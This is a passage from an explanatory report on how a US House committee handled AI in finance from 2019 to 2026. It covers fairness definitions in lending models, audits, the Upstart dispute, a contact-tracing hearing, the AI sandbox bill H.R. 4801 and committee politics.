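Philip Thomas of the University of Massachusetts Amherst had worked on loan data, but he gave the panel a simpler example, in which his team used entrance exam scores to predict the grades of university applicants. Three standard algorithms predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, with a total bias of about 0.3 grade points. His method, which he called a Seldonian algorithm, cut the bias to below 0.05 with only a small loss of accuracy. The user defines what counts as unfair, and the algorithm produces a model that avoids it with high probability.

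The user still has to choose a definition of fairness. Thomas said researchers had proposed more than 20, and many of them conflict. One requires the average prediction to be the same for men and women. Another requires the average error to be the same. Suppose the women in a class really go on to average 3.2 and the men 2.8:

| | Prediction for women | Error for women | Prediction for men | Error for men |
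|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal average predictions | 3.0 | −0.2 | 3.0 | +0.2 |
| Equal average errors | 3.2 | 0 | 2.8 | 0 |

A better algorithm cannot prevent this, because the average error is the average prediction minus the average real grade. If two groups have the same average prediction but their average real grades differ by 0.4, their average errors must also differ by 0.4. The same is true for a human admissions officer, or for a lender whose groups of applicants default at different average rates.

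Ghani listed five things that people might mean by a fair lending system:

- The lender wrongly rejects the same number of Black and white applicants.
- Every applicant has the same chance of a wrongful rejection, whatever their race.
- Among the people it rejects, the same share of each race would have repaid.
- Among the people who should get loans, it rejects the same share of each race.
- Its lending narrows the racial gap in home ownership.

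Even the first two conflict if the groups differ in size. If a lender wrongly rejects 10 of 100 Black applicants and 10 of 1,000 white applicants, the numbers are equal, but the Black applicants' risk is ten times as high.

Ghani thought the choice should depend on what happens to people after the prediction. If a lender will use the model to refuse loans, the worst mistake is to flag someone who would have repaid. If an agency will use it to offer loan forgiveness, the worst mistake is to miss someone who needs help. He wanted the people affected to help make the choice, along with officials and developers. Foster called this ambitious, because such a group would need to understand the technical details.

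Kearns favoured limits on a model's results over limits on its inputs. For example, a lender could require that, among applicants who would have repaid, its model rejects a similar share of each race. He complained that consumer finance law usually restricts inputs, which does not prevent discrimination and can hurt the group it is meant to protect. None of the other witnesses disagreed when Sean Casten asked.

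He acknowledged that a fairness rule will usually make a lending model less accurate, which means more defaults or fewer good loans, and that making a model fairer by race may make it less fair by sex. He also said the rules protect only groups, so a Black applicant can still be wrongly refused a loan as long as white applicants are wrongly refused at the same rate. Henry-Nickie added that in one study, forcing equal outcomes on two groups had hurt qualified members of the group it was meant to help.

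### Audits, self-tests and records

Foster suggested that outside experts could audit lending models, as accountants audit company books. He also raised the idea of making lenders test their own models regularly and send the results to regulators, since a model may change as it learns from new data. Kearns thought audits were practical because an auditor can measure most kinds of unfairness from a model's decisions, often without seeing the code.

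False rejections are harder to measure than Kearns implied. An auditor has to know how many rejected applicants would have repaid, and lenders' records don't show this. Kearns himself said that a lender would have to grant some loans at random to get truly unbiased data, and that firms rarely do this. An auditor could more easily compare approval rates or interest rates, but those are different tests of fairness.

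An auditor also needs to know the applicants' race. In earlier car loan cases, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau had estimated race from borrowers' names and addresses. Hill attacked this method in June, and Henry-Nickie agreed in February that the bureau's approach had become too political and had hurt consumers. Ghani wanted regulators to collect race, sex and income data where they needed it to measure outcomes, and to compare each model with the human decisions it would replace.

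Loudermilk put more emphasis on record-keeping. He wanted developers to log everything that goes into a model during training and rank it by importance, so that investigators could trace a suspected bias to its source. He compared this to a credit score, where a borrower can find out that paying on time helps and using up available credit hurts. He accepted that records were only a starting point. In Merrill's used-car example, a log would have listed mileage and home state without showing that the two together indicated race.

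Ghani agreed with him about the need for an audit trail showing what the developers wanted the system to do, what they told it to do and whether it did so. Ghani said algorithms typically do not make critical decisions alone, but Kearns said many lending decisions were already fully automated. Loudermilk was most worried about fully automated systems and suggested that rejected applicants might need a way to appeal to a person.

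Foster also asked whether competition would hurt a fair lender, since a rival without the same limits could take its profitable customers. Kearns knew of no research on that exact question. Ghani doubted that profits would necessarily fall, because lenders had never tried lending to some of the people they excluded and might find good customers among them.

### The dispute over Upstart

Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning and alternative data, was the closest thing the panel had to a test case. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave the company a no-action letter about its model's compliance with certain fair lending rules. In return, Upstart had to test the model regularly and share the results. Henry-Nickie told the panel that Upstart's approach had increased approvals by nearly 30 percent and lowered interest rates by as much as 17 percent, and that the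 bureau reported no evidence of fair lending disparities in the company's data.

A week before the hearing, the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, published "Educational Redlining", a report arguing that lenders' use of education data penalized people who had attended community colleges and colleges that mainly serve minority students. The staff memo cited the report as a reason to doubt the no-action policy. Foster entered the report and a reply from Upstart into the record, but no member questioned the witnesses about either.

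The bureau's results and the report's criticism could both be correct. A lender using a new model may approve more people of every race than it would with an older one, yet still charge a graduate of a historically Black college more than someone with the same income and credit history from another college. Overall approval figures would not reveal this. A regulator would have to change only the college on an application, see whether the offer changed, and then decide whether any difference in repayment justified the change.

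### July 8, 2020: contact tracing and privacy

At the last hearing, members met by video to discuss how phones could help trace people who had been exposed to COVID-19. Foster imagined a state that tracked every card purchase, web search and phone, according to the transcript, the House Financial Services Committee's *Exposure Notification and Contact Tracing* (2021). He thought such tracking would probably suppress the virus quickly, but with a tremendous loss of liberty. He was interested in a milder version, in which infected people could volunteer their financial data.

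Loudermilk insisted that tracing stay voluntary and doubted that enough people would trust it. He cited polling in which about two-thirds of Americans said they would not trust an app from a big technology company or the federal government. He wanted Congress to pass a federal consumer privacy law, which the country lacked. But he thought most of the subject belonged to the Energy and Commerce Committee, which was to hold its own hearing the next day.

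Much of the privacy dispute was about the technology. Brian McClendon, who had led the teams behind Google Maps, said satellite location data was too imprecise to show who had stood close together, and that anyone who knew where a person lived and worked could identify them from it. He preferred a system from Apple and Google that uses short-range Bluetooth signals. The House Financial Services Committee's staff memo *Exposure Notification and Contact Tracing* (2020) explains that each phone sends out a random number that changes every 10 to 20 minutes, and nearby phones store it. Users who test positive can upload their own numbers. Other phones then download those numbers and check for matches, so no central computer has a record of who met whom.

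Foster noted that this had a limit, since someone who had met only one person all week would know who was infected. Ramesh Raskar of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was also building tracing apps, replied that public health depends more on confidentiality than on complete anonymity.

Low take-up was a bigger problem. Both people in an encounter need the app, so if 40 percent of the population installs it, it detects only 16 percent of exposures (0.4 × 0.4). McClendon hoped for 60 or 70 percent, but even at 70 percent the app would detect just under half of exposures. Alma Adams, a North Carolina Democrat, pointed out that older and poorer people, who were at greater risk from the virus, were less likely to own a smartphone. McClendon could say only that they would benefit if the apps reduced infections overall.

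Contact tracing was relevant to finance because banks wanted to reopen their offices. Foster said 32 percent of businesses were using it to protect their workers, but according to the staff memo, the same survey found that 32 percent of financial services executives were considering it. Only four states had announced plans to use the Apple and Google system.

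## The committee's work on AI in finance from 2021 to 2026

### What the task force left behind

The task force could report findings and recommendations to the full committee, but it does not appear to have published any that both parties endorsed. At the end of 2020, its main product was the record of its six hearings. Republican staff then wrote up their party's conclusions in *The Cutting Edge of Finance* (House Financial Services Committee Republicans, 2021), which also covered the financial technology task force.

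The staff wanted banks to use machine learning to catch fraud, comply with rules and make better lending decisions. They also wanted explainability, meaning that banks should be open about what data a model uses, how it reaches decisions and whether it improves on the old process. They drew heavily on Rayid Ghani, the Republicans' witness in February 2020, who had said that developers can set an algorithm to balance accuracy against fairness between groups. Yet they warned that altering AI to serve a "socially progressive agenda" could become a dangerous distraction. In practice, Ghani's method is hard to separate from what they warned against, because it also means changing a model to get fairer results.

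Much of their case for alternative data came from Upstart, the online lender. Its chief executive, Dave Girouard, had told Lynch's task force in July 2019 that only 45 percent of Americans could get credit on a bank's terms, although 83 percent had never defaulted on a loan. The gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who have never borrowed cannot default, and someone who repaid a small loan might not manage a large one.

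Citing the company's own figures, Girouard also said that Upstart's model approved 27 percent more borrowers than a traditional lending model, at interest rates 3.57 percentage points lower. That is about $357 a year less in interest for each $10,000 owed. In the same figures, the model approved 95 percent more borrowers with credit scores of 620 to 660, just below what many banks want.

The staff cited two other studies, in which most people's credit scores rose when they included rent or utility bills. In the first, 76 percent of sampled New York City tenants stood to gain, and in the second, 77 percent of the people sampled did. But both studies added only positive payments, so scores were likely to rise. A lender that collected the full payment history would also see the missed bills.

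The Republican staff went further on identity than Jeremy Grant had in 2019. Grant would have kept the Social Security number as an identifier, but the staff wanted to end its use for both identifying and verifying customers.

### 2021–2022: a second term under Foster

Waters renewed both task forces in April 2021. Foster again chaired the AI panel, with Anthony Gonzalez of Ohio as ranking member. Waters wanted the task forces to find out whether the technologies were serving consumers, investors and small businesses, according to Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee reauthorizes fintech, AI task forces* (2021).

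The panel held four more hearings, mostly on subjects it had covered before. On May 7, 2021, it returned to algorithmic bias, this time in housing as well as lending, and discussed how developers could design AI to reduce racial disparities. The July 16 hearing was about how people could prove their identity online without giving up privacy, and Grant testified again. On October 13 the members discussed the ethics of AI and what standards companies should follow. The last hearing, on May 13, 2022, was about regtech, and officials from federal regulators discussed how AI could help with supervision and compliance.

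Republicans won the House that November. McHenry, the new chair, gave financial technology to a permanent subcommittee under Hill instead of reviving the task force, so AI no longer had a panel of its own.

### 2023–2024: the working group and its report

The committee returned to AI in finance because of generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request. In January 2024 McHenry and Waters set up a bipartisan working group, led by Hill and Lynch. In a July 2024 statement carried by Publicnow (2024), Waters presented the group as a continuation of the work she had started as chair.

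According to the law firm Mintz (2024), the group held six roundtables with regulators, companies and other interested parties. One dealt with national security and illicit finance. On July 18, 2024, the committee published the staff's findings as "AI Innovation Explored", which describes how banks, housing companies and government agencies were already using AI.

Regulators had disagreed about whether they needed new laws, according to the American Bankers Association's ABA Banking Journal. Some told the group they could manage AI with their existing powers, others thought legislation could help, and some expected gaps to appear as the technology spread. Witnesses at the first hearing in 2019 had split in much the same way.

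The staff addressed most of their recommendations to the committee itself. They wanted it to make sure that regulators had the right focus and tools, keep working on data privacy law, and learn more from regulators about AI's effect on jobs. None of this would have required a bank to do anything new. Mintz thought the committee was very unlikely to pass AI legislation before the end of that Congress.

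The full committee held a hearing on the report five days after it came out. According to the House Financial Services Committee's memo (2024), the witnesses included Lisa Rice of the National Fair Housing Alliance and the chief technology officer of Scale AI, which prepares data for training AI models.

In December 2024, a month before McHenry retired from Congress, he and Waters introduced a resolution and a bill on AI in finance and housing. The resolution, a nonbinding statement of the House's opinion, would have recognized the growing use of AI in the two industries and supported the committee's continued oversight. The bill, which Waters led, would have ordered federal studies of how the industries use AI, including the benefits and risks. Both measures expired when the Congress ended on January 3, 2025.

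### 2025: Hill takes the chair

In December 2024, House Republicans' steering committee chose Hill, the task force's first ranking member, to lead the full committee (ABA Banking Journal, *Rep. French Hill tapped to chair House Financial Services Committee*, 2024). The subcommittee he had led became the Subcommittee on Digital Assets, Financial Technology, and Artificial Intelligence, under Bryan Steil of Wisconsin. AI replaced "Inclusion" in the name, according to Ballotpedia's *U.S. House Committee on Financial Services*. Lynch is the subcommittee's senior Democrat, and Foster and Sylvia Garcia are members.

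AI therefore falls under a permanent subcommittee, as it did not in 2019, though the subcommittee also covers cryptocurrency and other financial technology.

Hill's main AI bill, the Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act (H.R. 4801), would create regulatory sandboxes, the trials under lighter rules that Nicol Turner-Lee had supported in 2019. He introduced it on July 29, 2025, with Steil and two Democrats, Ritchie Torres of New York and Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey. He had backed an earlier version, introduced on August 5, 2024. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsored a companion bill, S. 2528, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan, Bicameral Bill to Promote AI in Financial Services* (2025).

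The committee took up the bill at hearings on September 18 and December 10, 2025, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 4801 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The December hearing, before the full committee, was titled "From Principles to Policy: Enabling 21st Century AI Innovation in Financial Services". The title suggests a large shift in emphasis since the task force's first hearing, which Foster opened by asking how anyone could be sure a model was unbiased. Consumer groups submitted their objections to the bill for the December hearing.

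### How the sandbox would work

The committee amended H.R. 4801 before sending it to the House, so the details may have changed since July 2025. The introduced text, U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2025), describes the purpose as letting firms experiment with AI "without expectation of enforcement actions". The process would run roughly as follows:

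1. Seven financial regulators each set up an "AI Innovation Lab" or give the job to an existing office. They include the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the credit union regulator.
2. A firm applies to run an "AI test project". It names the regulations or statutes it wants the agency to waive or modify, and proposes another way to comply. It also describes its risk controls, the limits of the test and the date on which it will end.
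3. The agency reviews the application. If it misses the deadline in the bill, the application can take effect automatically.
4. The firm runs the test on the agreed terms. As long as it follows them, it does not face enforcement under the rules the agency has waived.
5. The firm reports what it learned, and regulators can use the results when they write permanent rules.

Orrick's *House Financial Services Committee introduces new bill regulating AI in financial services* (2025) and PolicySoup's *H.R. 4801 (119th) Bill Overview* describe the application requirements. The summary in congress.wiki's *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* mentions automatic approval and a minimum length for tests.

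Suppose a rule required an employee to review every alert about a suspicious payment, and a bank wanted AI to dismiss the obvious false alarms. The bank could ask its regulator to waive the rule for 20,000 alerts and, in exchange, offer to have employees check a random tenth of those the AI dismissed. If the test went well, the regulator would have some evidence for changing the rule for everyone.

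### The arguments over the sandbox

Hill argues that regulators and companies need to learn together because the technology changes faster than the rules. A bank unsure whether a new use of AI is legal may never try it, so the regulator never finds out whether the old rule was necessary. Supporters also argue that the bill would help the United States compete in AI. In *Credit union-backed fraud, AI bills clear House committee*, America's Credit Unions says it wrote in support before the committee voted. The trade group's members could be among the firms that apply.

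In a December 9 letter, Consumer Reports (2025) objected to what it saw as the bill's premise, that firms should be able to exempt themselves from consumer protection law simply because they use AI. The next day, the privacy group EPIC (2025) announced that it had joined 64 other organizations in a letter led by Americans for Financial Reform. EPIC said the bill would let financial companies use AI without oversight or enforcement, and warned of discrimination, fraud and misinformation about financial products.

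EPIC's description is overstated if the agencies do their job, because they could reject an application and the firm would have to keep to the agreed terms. The weak point is automatic approval, because an agency with too few qualified staff could let an application through without judging it. In 2019, the committee's staff had doubted that regulators had the expertise to oversee cloud computing. If the committee's amendment removed automatic approval, this objection would be much weaker.

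A test may also be too small to reveal rare but serious mistakes. In the example above, suppose the software wrongly dismissed 10 alerts about real crimes. If employees checked a random tenth of its dismissals, they would have about a 35 percent chance of finding none of the 10 (0.9¹⁰). The bank could then report in good faith that it had found no wrongly dismissed alerts. Larger samples and tests on old cases where investigators already know the answer would help.

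Upstart's 2017 no-action letter worked in a similar way, and the test results the company gave the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau are a fair argument for the bill. But those results did not settle the dispute over the company's use of education data. The case for a sandbox would be stronger if firms had to publish enough of their results for others to check.

### The bills of 2026

A member introduced H. Res. 1007, on oversight of AI in finance and housing, on January 16, 2026, according to govinfo's *Committee on Financial Services (House)*. It covers mostly the same subjects as the McHenry–Waters resolution. An amendment published by the House Financial Services Committee states that small banks may lack the money and staff to develop their own models, and that AI may make financial firms more dependent on outside suppliers. Foster had raised the first problem at the task force's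 opening hearing. The amendment would express a view about the committee's role, but it would not fund small banks or impose requirements on large suppliers.

The committee took up a group of technology bills on May 13, 2026, and approved the sandbox bill by 33 votes to 19, according to an account from ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association, carried in Mass Insider (2026). ACA International calls this strong bipartisan support, though more than a third of the members voting were against the bill. It also traces the bill to the committee's working group and to a separate, House-wide task force on AI. The link to the House-wide task force is doubtful, since the first version of the bill appeared four months before that task force published its report.

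Members were much more united about fraud. Nobody voted against the AI PLAN Act, from Zach Nunn, an Iowa Republican, and Jim Himes, a Connecticut Democrat. It would require the executive branch to draw up a strategy against the use of AI in financial crime. A bill requiring a study of fraud detection technology, with special attention to community banks, passed with one vote against. The margins were probably wide because both bills call for planning or research by agencies without waiving existing protections.

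| Measure | What it would do | Committee status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 4801, Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act | Create sandboxes for AI at financial regulators | Approved 33–19, May 13, 2026; reported to the House with an amendment, June 24, 2026 |
| H.R. 2152, AI PLAN Act | Require a strategy against AI-enabled financial crime | Approved 52–0, May 13, 2026 |
| H.R. 8671, Bank Fraud Technology Advancement Act | Require a study of technology for detecting fraud | Approved 52–1, May 13, 2026 |
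| H.R. 8278, FUTURES Act | Promote better use of technology in bank supervision | On the markup agenda for May 13, 2026 |
| H. Res. 1007 | State the House's view on overseeing AI in finance and housing | Introduced January 16, 2026 |

The reported version of the sandbox bill, U.S. House of Representatives' *Unleashing AI Innovation in Financial Services Act* (2026), gives the date the bill returned to the House. The whole House could then vote on it. Any of these measures that the current Congress does not finish will expire on January 3, 2027, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

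### Cyber attacks, an AI bubble and the next chair

By autumn 2026, committee Democrats were also worried about the money going into AI companies. On October 29, Waters and Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, put forward a resolution against a government bailout if an AI bubble burst. The announcement, House Financial Services Committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Maxine Waters and Congressional Progressive Caucus Chair Greg Casar* (2026), presents the resolution as a choice between helping big technology companies and protecting the public. It treats the AI industry as a possible source of financial trouble, while the 2019 hearings had treated AI mainly as a tool that financial firms use.

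In November, Foster, now the senior Democrat on the financial institutions subcommittee, had draft legislation to modernize the data that banks report to the Federal Reserve and to have the Fed test open-source software (Bracken, 2026, *House Financial Services Dem seeks Fed open-source demos, real-time data*). The proposals are close to the regtech that his task force studied in 2019 and 2022.

Waters issued a statement on November 16 about technical disruptions at major banks. Four days later, in American Banker's *Q&A* (2026), she said banks had been "basically invaded" and that Congress needed to understand how to protect them from cyber attack. She named AI as a separate interest and, in that answer, did not blame it for the attacks.

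On December 1, committee members questioned officials from the Federal Reserve and three other regulators of banks and credit unions after a breach of a Treasury system. The officials said they were being vigilant, according to *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* (Bracken, 2026).

Democrats won the House in November 2026, so one of them will replace Hill as chair in January 2027. Waters, who is 88, has asked her colleagues for two final years in the post, according to a New York Times passage quoted in Political Wire's *Maxine Waters Pushes to Keep Her Post* (December 5, 2026). Sean Casten, who sat on the original task force, is running against her. Democratic leaders were neutral in October, according to Wu and Mueller's *Jeffries neutral in Financial Services Committee clash* (2026).

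Foster was also considering a bid at that point. Roll Call predicted in *‘Tough road’ seen for Waters’ rivals at Financial Services* (2026) that the two challengers would give climate change and AI more attention than the committee traditionally had, with climate as Casten's main interest. The Congressional Black Caucus and most of the committee's Democrats supported Waters, and in late November American Banker still described Casten as the underdog.

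Waters told American Banker that oversight would be her top mission. She plans to make housing the committee's main focus and also to work on AI in finance. New laws will be harder to pass, because Democrats lack the votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto.
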